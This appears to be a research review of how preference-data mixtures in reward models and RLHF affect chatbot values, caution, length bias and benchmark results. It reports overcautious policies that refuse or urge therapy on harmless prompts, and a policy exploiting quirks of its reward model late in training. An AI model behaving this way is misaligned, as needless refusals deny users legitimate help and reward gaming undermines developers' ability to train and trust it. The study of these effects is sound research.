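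A reward model can inherit values from instruction tuning as well as pretraining, because developers often start from an instruction-tuned model. Bhatia and colleagues found that instruction tuning had large effects. Training a Llama model to imitate WildChat, a set of real chatbot conversations, raised neutral answers on immigration by 38 points. Training the same model on Alpaca, a synthetic instruction dataset, raised neutral answers by one point and supportive answers by 15.

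Preference training can also make a reward model favor one side of a subject that the data never mention. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, trained reward models to score true statements above false ones. They used four datasets, after removing the little political content they could find, and three sizes of Pythia, an open language model. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the reward models scored left-leaning political statements above right-leaning ones on average, and the gap was usually wider in larger models.

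A simple model based on three-word sequences showed a similar leaning on only one of the datasets, so wording alone doesn't seem to explain the result. Pythia may have already learned to associate some left-leaning positions, such as those on climate change, with factual writing. Rewarding truth would then reward those positions too. Fulay and colleagues don't settle on a cause, and testing this explanation would require base models with different pretraining.

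The two responses in almost every comparison differ in length, so preference data has many chances to shape how a reward model scores length. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on concise and padded versions of correct answers to school mathematics problems. An older model preferred the padded answers. Several newer ones, trained on data curated to remove that preference, penalised padding and sometimes scored a wrong answer above a correct but wordy one. The older model also had a different architecture, so the data may not be the whole cause, but curation does seem able to reverse a preference when so many comparisons bear on it.

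### Whose opinions do reward models match?

Elle converted seven public reward models' scores to percentages and compared them with the answers of 60 demographic groups to 493 Pew Research Center survey questions. The range of 0.73 to 0.93 given earlier is for a second dataset, PRISM, where a model called Beaver had the lowest value and the larger of two Pythia-based models had the highest.

These models differ in both their base models and their preference data, so the range can't be attributed to either. The closest to a controlled comparison is between the two Pythia-based models, both developed by OpenAssistant. The one with 1.4 billion parameters scored 0.83, so the two differ by about half the range across all seven models. Size is a plausible cause, but the models' names suggest that they also had different amounts of training.

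The seven models agreed more closely on which groups they matched best. The average correlation between their rankings of the groups was 0.67, and the best matches were with people from the American South and people with less formal education. This shared ordering might come from overlapping pretraining text, similar preference data, or the measure itself. If a model gives all the options similar scores, its percentages are nearly equal and best match the groups with the most evenly divided opinions.

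Describing a person in the prompt, for example by age or income, did little to bring the scores closer to the opinions of that person's group. Most models matched the groups better without the description. A developer who dislikes the opinions a reward model has inherited probably can't correct them by adding such descriptions.

Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested 27 reward models and studied five closely. The leading models tended to give higher scores to completions that went against stereotypes about race and religion, but also to completions that matched stereotypes about gender and profession. Across 24 models, those with better RewardBench scores avoided racial stereotypes more (a correlation of 0.56), but not gender stereotypes (−0.37).

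We would expect this pattern if safety data contained many comparisons about racial and religious abuse but few about, say, whether a nurse is a man or a woman. The study didn't examine the models' training data, so this explanation is untested. To test it, researchers could train several base models on mixtures with different shares of comparisons about gender and check whether the stereotypes weaken in every base model as that share rises.

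## How far do changes in the mixture reach the trained policy?

A change in the preference mixture affects people who use a chatbot only if it changes what the policy writes, because they never see the reward model's scores. Reinforcement learning can magnify a change in those scores or eliminate it.

### How training acts on a difference in scores

In the earlier formula for the ideal policy, a lead in score multiplies a response's odds by more when the penalty β for moving away from the starting model is weaker. Bai and colleagues set β at only 0.001. A lead of 0.01 would then multiply the odds by about 22,000, so almost any difference in scores would decide the ideal policy's behaviour. Real training stops far short of that ideal. Bai and colleagues suspected that their penalty did very little for most of training and might have been unnecessary. With a penalty this weak, the trained policy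 depends heavily on which score differences training acts on first.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed this for policy gradient methods, the usual family of algorithms for this stage. In the simplest version of their model, which treats the possible responses to a prompt as unrelated to each other, the push on a response y is

π(y) · (r(y) − V)

Here π(y) is the probability that the policy writes y, r(y) is y's score, and V is the average score of the policy's current responses. The push is the rate at which training changes y's logit, the number that the policy converts into a probability.

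Suppose someone complains about a bad day at work. The policy gives plain advice 90% of the time, urges therapy 9% of the time, and writes something more thoughtful 1% of the time. The reward model scores these responses 0, 0.8 and 1, so the average score, V, is 0.082. The push is 0.065 on the therapy response and 0.009 on the thoughtful one. Training favours the therapy response about seven times as strongly, despite its lower score, because the policy already writes it nine times as often. Shang and colleagues proved that a policy can stay stuck on a mediocre response like this for an arbitrarily long time if the best response is rare enough at the start.

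If a different mixture lowered the therapy response's score to −0.2, the score would be below the average, and training would push the response down instead of up. A change in the mixture therefore affects the policy most when it moves a common response from one side of the policy's average to the other. It has much less effect if training was already pushing the response down, or if the policy almost never writes it. Shang and colleagues also proved that two sets of rewards produce nearly the same policy if they differ only on very improbable responses. For this to hold over longer training, those responses have to be rarer.

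These proofs cover a simplified policy with a single prompt, but Shang and colleagues saw the same effect in a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters. They trained it to satisfy two constraints at once, such as starting the response with a verb. When the model already met one constraint much more often than the other, giving half the reward for each could lead it to learn only the easier one. Rewarding only responses that met both constraints could teach it both.

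Score differences can also be too small to have much effect. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that if a reward model gives similar scores to all the responses a policy tends to write, the policy improves slowly, however accurate the reward model is. Mixing conflicting sources narrows the gaps between scores. In the earlier two-source example, the learned gap was 1.59 when source 1 had a 90% share and −0.08 when it had 40%. Early in training, the push on the policy is proportional to the gap, so it would be about 20 times weaker in the second case. Where sources nearly cancel out, a policy may keep its starting behaviour, even though the formula for the ideal policy predicts a clear change. Some algorithms rescale the scores for each prompt, which would restore part of the push.

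Two policies compared late in training may differ partly for reasons other than their preference data. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used one to train policies and the other to check them. The two models agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the one used for training gave the policy higher scores. Because both halves came from the same mixture, the policy must have begun to exploit quirks of the reward model that the mixture hadn't determined.

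### The prompts form a second mixture

Reinforcement learning needs prompts but no labels, so a developer can choose its mix of coding questions, harmful requests and other prompts separately from the mix in the preference comparisons. The prompt mix affects the trained policy because training stops before the policy reaches the ideal, and because an update made for one prompt also changes the policy's behaviour on others. In theory, the mix wouldn't matter if training reached the ideal policy, whose response to a prompt depends only on the scores for that prompt, however often the prompt comes up.

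Bai and colleagues took 137,000 prompts from their comparison data and had a language model write another 369,000. Early in the project, many of their policies gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive. For example, they urged users who showed any displeasure to seek therapy or other professional help. Bai and colleagues concluded that training had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness.

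To check this, they tracked a 52-billion-parameter policy's scores on held-out prompts of each kind. On harmful prompts, its scores reached the top of the range found in the harmlessness comparisons. On ordinary prompts, its scores stayed well within the range for helpfulness, so the policy could probably still become more helpful.

Their explanation is that refusing is easy to learn. A reply like "I can't answer that" probably scores well on any harmful prompt, so the policy only has to recognise such prompts, while every helpful answer needs different content. The reward model also learned little about good answers from their harmlessness data, so it had little basis for scoring a flat refusal below a better reply, such as one that tries to talk the person out of a harmful plan.

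Bai and colleagues partly fixed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning, which doesn't require changing the reward model. For the longer term, they proposed collecting new harmlessness data in which workers pick the best response instead of the worst.

They didn't publish the prompt shares or a controlled comparison, so we can't tell how much the change achieved. But the case suggests that a policy can be over-cautious even if the reward model's data didn't contain too much harmlessness. A developer whose chatbot refuses too often can check both the mix of preference data and the prompt shares. The prompt shares are easier to change because they require no new labels or reward model.

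Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, changed the prompts while keeping the reward model fixed. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, to train Tulu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model based on Llama 2. They compared 60,908 prompts from UltraFeedback with the same number from a pool in which about 40% of the prompts were extra mathematics and coding questions. With each of four reward models, the extra questions lowered the policy's average benchmark score by 0.3 to 0.7 points and didn't consistently improve its mathematics or coding.

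Prompts aimed at a single test had more effect. When Ivison and colleagues used prompts from the training set of GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 46% to 62% in the best case, which used a reward model with 70 billion parameters. A smaller reward model trained only on UltraFeedback gave worse results with mathematics prompts than with UltraFeedback's own, perhaps because its scores were unreliable on unfamiliar prompts.

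Switching a policy based on Llama 3 8B to the mixed prompts, while keeping the same reward model, lowered its average score from 65.8 to 58.9 and its reasoning score from 60.8 to 40.6. This is one pair of runs, and unstable training could explain such a large drop.

### Do better reward models produce better policies?

Ivison and colleagues also compared reward models trained on UltraFeedback alone with reward models trained on a larger mixture that added HelpSteer, HH-RLHF, Stack Exchange, an AI-generated dataset called Nectar, and a mathematics dataset called PRM800K. They then used each reward model to train the same policy on UltraFeedback prompts. The best-of-16 column shows results from a simpler method, in which the starting policy writes 16 responses and the reward model picks one.

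| Reward model | RewardBench | Best-of-16 average | Trained policy, GSM8K | Trained policy, AlpacaEval 2 | Trained policy, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 56.9 | 53.0 | 26.1 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | 58.3 | 51.0 | 25.7 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 61.1 | 58.0 | 26.7 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | 60.6 | 51.5 | 31.6 | 61.8 |

At the smaller size, the mixture raised the reward model's RewardBench score by almost 19 points, but the policy's overall score fell from 62.2 to 61.6. All four policies scored well above the starting model's 56.8.

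At the larger size, the mixture barely changed the RewardBench score but did change the policy. The policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which tests general instruction following, rose by about five points. Its GSM8K accuracy fell by 6.5 points, although the mixture included mathematics data. Most of this change does not show up in the overall average.

The larger mixture also contained more comparisons, so its effect can't be attributed to the shares alone. The choice of prompts may also have favoured UltraFeedback. On prompts like UltraFeedback's, much of the relevant training signal probably still came from UltraFeedback, so the added sources could have changed the scores there less than on RewardBench's more varied prompts. But the reward models trained on the mixture did no better with the extra mathematics and coding prompts, and their policies still trailed by 1.0 points at the smaller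 size and 1.3 at the larger.

In newer experiments, Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B with PPO. Before PPO, the policy averaged 54.1 over nine tasks. Nine of the reward models started from the Tulu family, as the policy did, and their training data covered the PPO prompts. Their RewardBench 2 scores ranged from about 50 to 69, yet all nine policies finished between 59.5 and 60.7. The benchmark scores were useful only for identifying bad reward models. Malik and colleagues deliberately trained three reward models on reversed preferences. These scored 42, 22 and 6, and their policies finished at 56.4, 54.2 and 38.0.

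Four of the 17 runs come close to isolating the effect of the mixture. Their reward models had the same base model, learning rate and number of passes over the data, and PPO used prompts from the Tulu preference data in all four.

| Reward model's data | Skywork share | RewardBench 2 | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu only, first run | 0% | 60.0 | 59.5 |
| Tulu only, second run | 0% | 59.1 | 60.3 |
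| Tulu and Skywork | 23% | 67.9 | 60.4 |
| Skywork only | 100% | 65.6 | 58.5 |

Adding Skywork to Tulu raised the reward model's benchmark score by about eight points but the policy's score by less than one, about the same as the gap between the two Tulu-only runs. Skywork alone produced the worst policy of the four, despite a better benchmark score than Tulu alone. Malik and colleagues attribute this to the Skywork reward model not having trained on prompts like those used in PPO. It also had less than a third as much training data.

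A mismatch between the reward model's base model and the policy's did more harm. The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest RewardBench 2 scores of all 17, between 69 and 73, but the policies trained with them scored between 54.5 and 56.4, little better than before training. In these runs, the reward model's base affected the policy more than whether its data came from Tulu, Skywork or both. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model instead of using the finished reward model.

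The same Llama-based reward models were the best of the 17 at choosing among 16 finished responses. Across 113 reward models, the correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and performance at this task was 0.87. The task only requires a reward model to accurately score the kinds of responses the starting model already writes. PPO keeps changing the policy, so the reward model also has to accurately score responses that the starting model would rarely write.

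Shang and colleagues also found a weak link between a reward model's accuracy and the policy's improvement. They trained four small language models, with up to three billion parameters, using 13 reward models each. A separate reward model stood in for people's true preferences. The correlation was below 0.4 and in some cases negative. They saw similar trends when they measured accuracy on RewardBench 2, and when a GPT model judged the policies.

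They also tried a version of accuracy based on their theory, which doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if the response that should have lost still scores below the policy's average. It usually predicted improvement better than ordinary accuracy, but the correlation didn't reach 0.4. A developer who picks the mixture that gives the most accurate reward model may therefore not get the best policy.

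### Varying the share of safety data without a reward model

In *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) trained policies on mixtures with 0%, 15% and 100% safety data. They started from Aya 23, an eight-billion-parameter multilingual model, and worked in English, French, Spanish, Hindi, Russian and Arabic. For the safety data, they took 100 harmful prompts per language from native speakers and had a language model write variations. Two models answered these prompts, and GPT-4 chose the better answer. The general data used translated prompts from UltraFeedback.

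Their main method first trained the model to imitate the preferred responses and then applied DPO. Both steps train the policy directly on the preference data, so the experiment involved no reward model. The table shows results for the 15% mixture, with GPT-4 as the judge and the same translated harmful prompts in every language.

| Training | Harmful responses | Win rate against starting model |
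|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | n/a |
| Imitation only | 13.6% | 67.4% |
| DPO only | 22.4% | 48.0% |
| Imitation, then DPO | 14.2% | 71.0% |

With a 15% share of safety data, harmful responses fell by more than half and general answers improved. Nearly all the reduction in harm came from imitation. Adding DPO afterwards improved general answers a little more and left the harm rate about the same. The full method made translation worse, lowering the average score for translation into English from 37.8 to 29.5. Aakanksha and colleagues attribute this to the lack of translation examples in the training data.

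The paper plots harm rates for all three mixtures but gives overall figures for harm and general quality only at 15%. It therefore doesn't show how much general quality a policy loses at 100%, though Aakanksha and colleagues expected a loss. The mixtures also differed in size, with about 60,000 comparisons at 0%, 35,457 at 15% and 5,457 at 100%. Going from 15% to 100% removed 30,000 general comparisons and added no safety data.

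The training method and the preference labels both affected the harm rate at more than one share of safety data. In all three mixtures, DPO after imitation gave a harm rate 8 to 10 points lower than DPO alone. Imitating the preferred responses instead of randomly chosen ones lowered the harm rate by 7.4 points with 15% safety data and by 12.2 points with 100%.

The kind of safety data also affected how safe the policy was, even when the share of safety data stayed the same. Aakanksha and colleagues separated universal harms, which people recognise everywhere, from harms specific to a culture, such as slurs against a local group. They kept the safety share at 15% and trained one policy on both kinds and another on culture-specific harms alone. The second policy gave fewer harmful responses to prompts about both universal harms (8.0% against 12.9%) and culture-specific harms (7.6% against 10.6%).

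Harm fell in all six languages, but the size of the drop depended on the test. On prompts written by native speakers, it fell most in Arabic (79%) and Hindi (72%) and least in French (32%). Aakanksha and colleagues suggest that the training helps most in languages that made up less of the starting model's training data. But on the translated prompts, which were the same in every language, harm fell by 69% in English and only 43% in Hindi. After the full training, human annotators judged 30.5% of responses harmful, about twice GPT-4's 14.4%, though they also found a large improvement over the starting model.

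### How much of the evidence is about reward models?

Many of the experiments that test how a mixture affects the trained policy use DPO. Examples include the UltraMix study and the AutoMixAlign baselines, where switching between pooled and equal sampling greatly changes the policy's behaviour. In DPO, a single set of proportions determines both which preferences the policy learns and how often it trains on each kind of prompt, so the results don't show which of the two caused a change. With a separate reward model, a developer can set them independently.

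Ivison and colleagues provide a rough check on how well DPO results carry over to PPO. They trained policies on each of five datasets with DPO and with PPO, using a reward model trained on the same comparisons for PPO. The datasets ranked in the same order by overall score under both methods, with 6.3 points between the best and the worst.

DPO and PPO differed more in their effects on particular behaviours. Data from the Chatbot Arena, whose voters dislike refusals, lowered the policy's safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO but only to 79.4 with PPO. Nectar raised truthfulness from 56.6 to 68.1 with DPO and to 60.1 with PPO. DPO therefore seems to be a fair guide to which source gives the better policy overall, but a poor one to how far a particular value will shift. The PPO runs don't isolate the reward model's effect, because each took its prompts from the same dataset as its comparisons.

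The same problem affects an experiment in which Bai and colleagues compared two reward models by comparing the policies trained with them. One reward model used about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons from the first round of collection, and the other used about 15,000 from each of three rounds. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixture. The total number of comparisons was the same, but the reinforcement learning prompts also changed. The later rounds also used responses from better models, so the result is better evidence about the quality of the responses than about conflicting values.

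The remaining evidence is the comparison between UltraFeedback and the larger mixture, and the four runs with Tulu and Skywork data. Both changed the reward model's data while keeping the prompts and the starting policy fixed. But the amount of data changed along with the mixture's proportions, and the results are mostly averages over general benchmarks. None of these studies varied only the share of harmlessness data in the reward model's training set and counted how often the trained policy refused.

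The compute required is one likely reason. By Malik and colleagues' figures, training a reward model with eight billion parameters takes 64 GPU-hours per pass over the data, while a PPO run takes about 770. Repeating the eleven-mixture sweep of 2022 at that size would take about 700 GPU-hours for the reward models alone, or about 9,000 in total if one policy were also trained from each.

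## How do developers choose proportions?

Developers usually describe the data they used, sometimes with a reason for the mix, but seldom publish experiments that compare many mixtures. Their reports show four practices: pooling every available comparison, giving sources equal shares, copying or adjusting an earlier ratio, and running ablations, which are training runs that add, remove or resize one part of the mixture. Some developers combine several practices.

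Outsiders know very little about the mix of preference data used to train the most popular chatbots. Lambert writes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the textbook mentioned earlier, that even the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. The examples below come from developers who are more open than most.

### Llama 2's two mixtures

In 2023 Meta gave an unusually specific account of the preference data behind its chatbot Llama 2-Chat. Meta had about 1.4 million comparisons of its own and 1.5 million from public datasets. More than two-thirds of the public comparisons came from Stack Exchange, which would have supplied 36% of the mixture if Meta had pooled all the data. Instead, Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, each on its own mixture.

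Meta trained its helpfulness reward model on all of its helpfulness comparisons, plus an equal amount of data sampled from its safety comparisons and public datasets. How much of that second half was safety data is unclear from Meta's description. If safety and public data contributed equally, safety data made up 25% of the mixture. If Meta sampled from the two combined, the share depended on how much safety data it had, and its table combines helpfulness and safety data into one total. Meta kept the public data because it saw no sign of harm and thought the data might make the reward model harder to exploit.

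For the safety model, Meta combined all its safety comparisons with Anthropic's harmlessness data, then added helpfulness data to make a mix of 90% safety data and 10% helpfulness data. Meta said it included the helpfulness data because it especially improved accuracy on pairs in which both responses were safe. This is plausible, because such pairs made up 47% of Meta's safety data. In another 35% both responses were unsafe, and only 18% paired a safe response with an unsafe one. When both responses are safe, labellers must be choosing on other grounds, and a model can learn those grounds from helpfulness data.

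Meta said it chose both recipes after "extensive experimentation" but published no results for other proportions, so we can't tell whether 5% or 20% would have worked as well as 10%. The finished safety model got 94.3% of pairs right when only the preferred response was safe. On the most common kind of pair, where both responses were safe, it got just 56.9% right even with the helpfulness data, little better than the 50% expected from guessing. Some of those pairs may have been too close for labellers to agree on.

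Meta did publish comparisons for smaller design choices in the same reward models. Widening the required score gap for strong preferences changed the helpfulness model's accuracy by half a point, and adding a term to the safety model's loss raised its accuracy by 0.8 points. The data mixtures could easily have affected accuracy more than either change.

Meta also published an experiment on the amount of safety data used to train the chatbot itself. It kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples and varied the number of safety examples from zero to about 100,000, or about 10% of the total. As safety data increased, safety scores improved and the average helpfulness score stayed level. The chatbot also refused more harmless requests, though refusals remained rare on ordinary prompts (about 0.05%) and were much more frequent on prompts that only sounded dangerous. The scores came from Meta's own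 reward models, so the experiment can't reveal a problem with the data mixtures used to train those models.

### Pooling whatever is available

For Llama 3, Meta used a single reward model and a simpler rule for choosing its data than for Llama 2. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained the reward model on all its preference data except pairs in which labellers found one response only slightly or marginally better. The paper describes this as following Llama 2, although neither of Llama 2's reward models had used all the data.

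General English made up 82% of the comparisons Meta collected for Llama 3, coding 7%, reasoning and tool use 6%, and other languages 5%. Meta reported these shares without giving a reason for them. The reward model may have trained on different shares, because Meta first removed comparisons between similar responses, which are probably more common in some categories than in others.

NVIDIA trained the reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) on 82,000 comparisons. HelpSteer2 supplied 10,000, HelpSteer3 supplied 36,000 after NVIDIA removed ties, and NVIDIA generated the rest with language models. NVIDIA tested several base models and found that the largest version of Qwen2.5 scored about three points higher on RewardBench than the smallest. It published no similar test of different data mixtures.

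When a developer pools all its preference data, the proportions depend on what it managed to collect. According to Lambert, buyers have to book specialist labelling, such as mathematics and coding, weeks in advance, and they often throw out much of the early data from a contract because its quality is poor. A small share of coding comparisons may therefore reflect a vendor's schedule more than the developer's view of how much coding matters.

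### Copying an earlier ratio

Some developers copy the mix from an earlier project. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) adopts the RLHF data of *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), which combines HelpSteer3, part of the Arena data and a synthetic safety set. The size of the safety set probably matters because Arena voters mark refusals down heavily. *EnGRICH* (2026) follows an earlier project's design for its 60,000 comparisons, 20% of which come with critiques based on human feedback. Copying makes new results easier to compare with old ones, but it doesn't test the ratio any further than the original project did.

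In this report, folklore means a ratio that developers pass on without a published test. One example is a 15% share of safety data. In their multilingual study, Aakanksha and colleagues called this mixture "a more realistic scenario of how production models are trained", but named no production model that used it. A few months later, in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) made 15% their default and called it typical of deployment, again without citing a source.

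The later study did test different proportions, using policies trained on 0%, 15% and 100% safety data. The table shows how far harmful responses fell compared with the starting model, and how often GPT-4 preferred each trained model's answers on general prompts.

| Safety share | Imitation: fall in harm | Imitation: win rate | DPO: fall in harm | DPO: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 41.4% | 70.0% | 39.2% | 70.7% |
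| 15% | 56.6% | 67.4% | 54.7% | 71.0% |
| 100% | 64.4% | 64.8% | 68.2% | 75.0% |

With imitation training, more safety data reduced harm but made general answers worse, so 15% safety data is a reasonable compromise. With DPO, safety data alone did better than the default mixture on both measures, which shows that how sensible a ratio looks can depend on the training method. Neither test counted refusals of harmless requests, so these results don't establish that 100% safety data is a good choice for a chatbot.

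### Equal shares

Some experimental evidence supports giving sources equal weight. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) used DPO to compare different mixes of two kinds of data: comparisons of responses from the model being trained, and comparisons of responses from other models. Each kind worked about equally well alone, and a balanced mixture worked best. But the two kinds differ in which model wrote the responses, so the result may not carry over to sources whose labellers want different things.

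*URPO* (2025) trains one model both to answer questions and to judge answers. In its experiments, equal parts of preference, reasoning and instruction data gave the best results, though nearly every ratio tested gave a better overall balance of abilities than the baseline. Preference data was essential, but adding more of it brought diminishing returns.

Equal shares depend on what the developer counts as a source, so they are less neutral than they sound. With three sources, each gets a third of the mixture. If the developer lists one of them as two datasets, perhaps because it came in two batches, that source's share rises to half.

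### Running ablations

The Allen Institute for AI has published more of its mixing experiments than most developers. *Tulu 3* (2024) reports 14 DPO runs that add or remove sources, with average benchmark scores between 60.5 and 62.3. For its eight-billion-parameter model, the team chose a mix with the same sources as the second-best run. Unlike the top run, this mix includes about 20,000 comparisons that train the model to follow precise instructions. The team accepted a slightly lower average in exchange for better instruction following.

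Two of the 14 runs are listed with the same sources but scored 62.3 and 61.3. Either repeated runs vary by that much or the two differed in some way that the table doesn't show. In both cases, most gaps between mixtures are too small to show which is better. The runs tested which sources to include, while each source's share depended mostly on how many comparisons it had. The largest source supplied 36% of the final mix and the smallest 4%.

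The team trained a separate reward model only once and did not try to tune it, partly because PPO took about 14 times as much computing as DPO. A PPO run took about 28 hours on two machines, while a DPO run took four hours on one.

*Olmo 3* (2025) comes closer to testing proportions. The team began with 100,000 prompts sampled almost evenly, but limited WildChat conversations to 35%. The only explanation for this limit is a footnote that reads, "If you read Wildchat prompts for a month, you would too." The team then removed one type of prompt at a time, or replaced half the mixture with extra prompts of one type.

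| Change to the mixture | Average score | Score on one programming test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.3 | 68.5 |
| Remove mathematics | 54.4 | 67.0 |
| Remove code | 53.6 | 65.9 |
| Remove safety | 51.0 | 51.0 |
| Add code | 51.1 | 51.7 |
| Add mathematics | 53.3 | 66.7 |
| Add chat | 53.0 | 68.3 |

Adding code prompts lowered the programming score by about 17 points, and so did removing safety prompts. *Olmo 3* concludes that the best ratios are hard to find systematically, because the type of prompt often doesn't match the skill that improves. These drops may also reflect an unstable programming test. The drop in the programming score accounts for more than half of the fall in the average when safety prompts are removed. None of the nine benchmarks measures safety, so the results don't show how removing safety prompts affected the model's refusals.

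The team finally built nine mixtures by hand, guided by what it called expert intuition, and found that they beat the nearly even sample, but its table of mixing results doesn't include them. In the final dataset, WildChat supplies about 12% of the prompts, far below the limit, and safety prompts make up about 10%. The team chose the final DPO model partly by judging informally how its answers felt to read.

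Other developers test proportions without publishing the full results. For the DPO stage of Llama 3, Meta ran several experiments on the ratio of adversarial, borderline and helpfulness examples, aiming to reduce both unsafe answers and unnecessary refusals. Meta found that models of different sizes needed different mixes, but did not disclose the ratios or the scores.

NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) compares reward models trained on different parts of its human-labelled data. A model trained on the general, science and coding parts scored highest on JudgeBench, a test of judging accuracy, but another model did better on RM-Bench. These experiments change which data is included in training, but they don't vary the proportions of a fixed set of sources.

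### How many choices rest on published tests?

The table lists the 13 choices described above.

| Choice | Proportions | Reason given | Published test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, helpfulness reward model | Half helpfulness, half other data | Experiments | None |
| Llama 2, safety reward model | 90% safety, 10% helpfulness | Accuracy on pairs of safe responses | None |
| Llama 3, reward model | Everything except close calls | Precedent | None |
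| Llama 3, safety data for DPO | Undisclosed | Experiments | None |
| *Nemotron-Cascade* | 56% public, 44% generated | None for the shares | None |
| *Nemotron-Cascade 2* | Same data as an earlier model | Precedent | None offered |
| *EnGRICH* | 20% with human critiques | Precedent | None offered |
| Aakanksha and colleagues | 15% safety | Typical of deployment | Three shares; DPO results favour 100% |
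| *HelpSteer3-Preference* | Selected parts of one dataset | Benchmark scores | Different parts |
| *Tulu 3* | Seven sources, mostly by size | Average score and target skills | Adding and removing sources |
| *Olmo 3* | Set by hand | Ablations and intuition | Removing and adding prompt types |
| *SIMPLEMIX* | Equal | Benchmark scores | Several ratios |
| *URPO* | Equal | Benchmark scores | Several ratios |

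Five of the 13 choices in the table rest on published evidence. Only three of those five (*Olmo 3*, *SIMPLEMIX* and *URPO*) tested different shares, and none of the three trained a separate reward model, as Bai and colleagues did when they tested proportions in 2022. The count is lenient, because it accepts any relevant experiment, even one that did not test the final mixture. It also leaves out developers who say nothing about their data, so the true fraction across the industry is probably lower.

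### Is folklore a problem?

Ratios passed on as folklore don't transfer well. A 10% share has less influence if its labels are careless or few of its comparisons bear on the disputed behaviour. The right share also varies with the model. Meta's safety mixes differed by model size, and the *Tulu 3* team used different sources for its larger model. Djuhera and colleagues also conclude that the best mixture depends on the task.

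A poor ratio can also worsen results without anyone noticing. In the DPO runs with 15% safety data, the default's win rate was four points lower than the all-safety mixture's, and its harm reduction was 13 points lower. Developers who adopted the default as standard practice without running the alternatives would not have known about the difference.

The most serious objection is that developers settle questions of value when they choose a ratio, without acknowledging it. A developer who copies a 15% safety share also copies a judgement about how cautious a chatbot should be. Where English-speaking labellers disagree with others about the same kind of request, Llama 3's reward model probably favours the English speakers' preferences, because general English makes up 82% of its data. Developers mostly justify their published mixtures by benchmark scores, and rarely discuss whose preferences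 should prevail or how many unnecessary refusals are acceptable.

A ratio may be a reasonable choice even if its developers published no evidence for it. Large reward models did about equally well across a wide range of splits in the 2022 sweep, so an approximate ratio may be good enough. Developers may also have good evidence from tests they never published, although outsiders can't check it. Meta says it ran such tests for both Llama 2 and Llama 3, and *Tulu 3* describes its 14 runs as only some of the team's experiments.

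The loss from using a rough ratio may also be small compared with the effort of finding a better one. Scores in the *Tulu 3* runs differ by less than two points. The developers of *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* reached a share of about 48% general data by trial and error. They later trained six models with shares from 10% to 60%, keeping everything else fixed, and found the best balance of safety and over-refusal between 40% and 50%, which supported their original choice, at least for a small model trained by imitation.

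But the low share of general data in an earlier version led to the over-refusal already described. A rough guess does little harm only if it falls within the range where the exact share matters little, and developers can't tell from the guess alone whether it does. Small differences in average scores don't show this either, because a model's refusals can change a great deal while its average barely moves. This defence of rough guesses is therefore much stronger for general quality than for values. A developer who borrows a ratio could check it by also training at half and at double that share, then comparing refusals of harmless requests as well as benchmark scores.

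## Can the weights of whole sources be found automatically?

Training at half and at double a borrowed share tests only a few mixtures. If shares vary in steps of ten percentage points, two sources allow 11 mixtures, four allow 286, and the seven sources in *Tulu 3*'s final mix allow 8,008. Training a full-sized model on each would take too much compute. Researchers have instead proposed predicting the best mixture from small training runs or adjusting the weights during the main run.

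### Searching with small models

Both ideas come from pretraining, where the sources are collections of web pages, books, code and other text. In *RegMix*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained 512 proxies, which are small models that stand in for a large one. Each had one million parameters and its own random mixture of 17 text sources. They fitted a regression to predict a model's result from the proportions in its mixture, used it to score a huge number of untried mixtures, and averaged the 100 with the best predicted results to get a mixture for a large model. Training all 512 proxies took about 2% of the computing needed to train one model with a billion parameters.

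The method assumes that the ranking of mixtures stays the same as models grow. To check this, Liu and colleagues trained 64 one-billion-parameter models on different mixtures. The rank correlation between the predicted and actual rankings was 0.97, and the mixture that the regression ranked first had the lowest loss.

Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, used only two small models to find the weights. They trained a reference model on the default proportions, then trained a proxy model while shifting weight towards the sources where its loss most exceeded the reference model's. They used the average of these weights over the proxy's training as the mixture for a model with eight billion parameters, which scored 6.5 points higher on language tasks than one trained on the default mixture. Training the two small models added 8% to the compute needed for the large one.

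The weights are less dependable than the improvement. A proxy with 280 million parameters raised the share of one web collection from 11% to 61%, while a proxy with a billion parameters favoured a different web collection. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) reports that DoReMi's weights also vary widely during training. Several different mixtures may work about equally well, so the weight a search gives a source is a poor measure of that source's importance.

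As of December 2026, no published study appears to have used proxy runs to search for the weights of preference-comparison sources. In *Data Strategies for Large Language Models*, a survey of data selection and mixing, Xu, Hao and colleagues (2026) note that most methods for the later stages of training are designed to train models to imitate example responses. The closest test, in *FastMix* (Tan, Wu and colleagues, 2026), was also on imitation training. The method used a single proxy and raised a source's weight when training on that source also lowered the loss on a validation set. The resulting mixture beat the next best method by 5.5 points, and the search took 2.2 GPU-hours, compared with more than 115 for methods that train many proxies.

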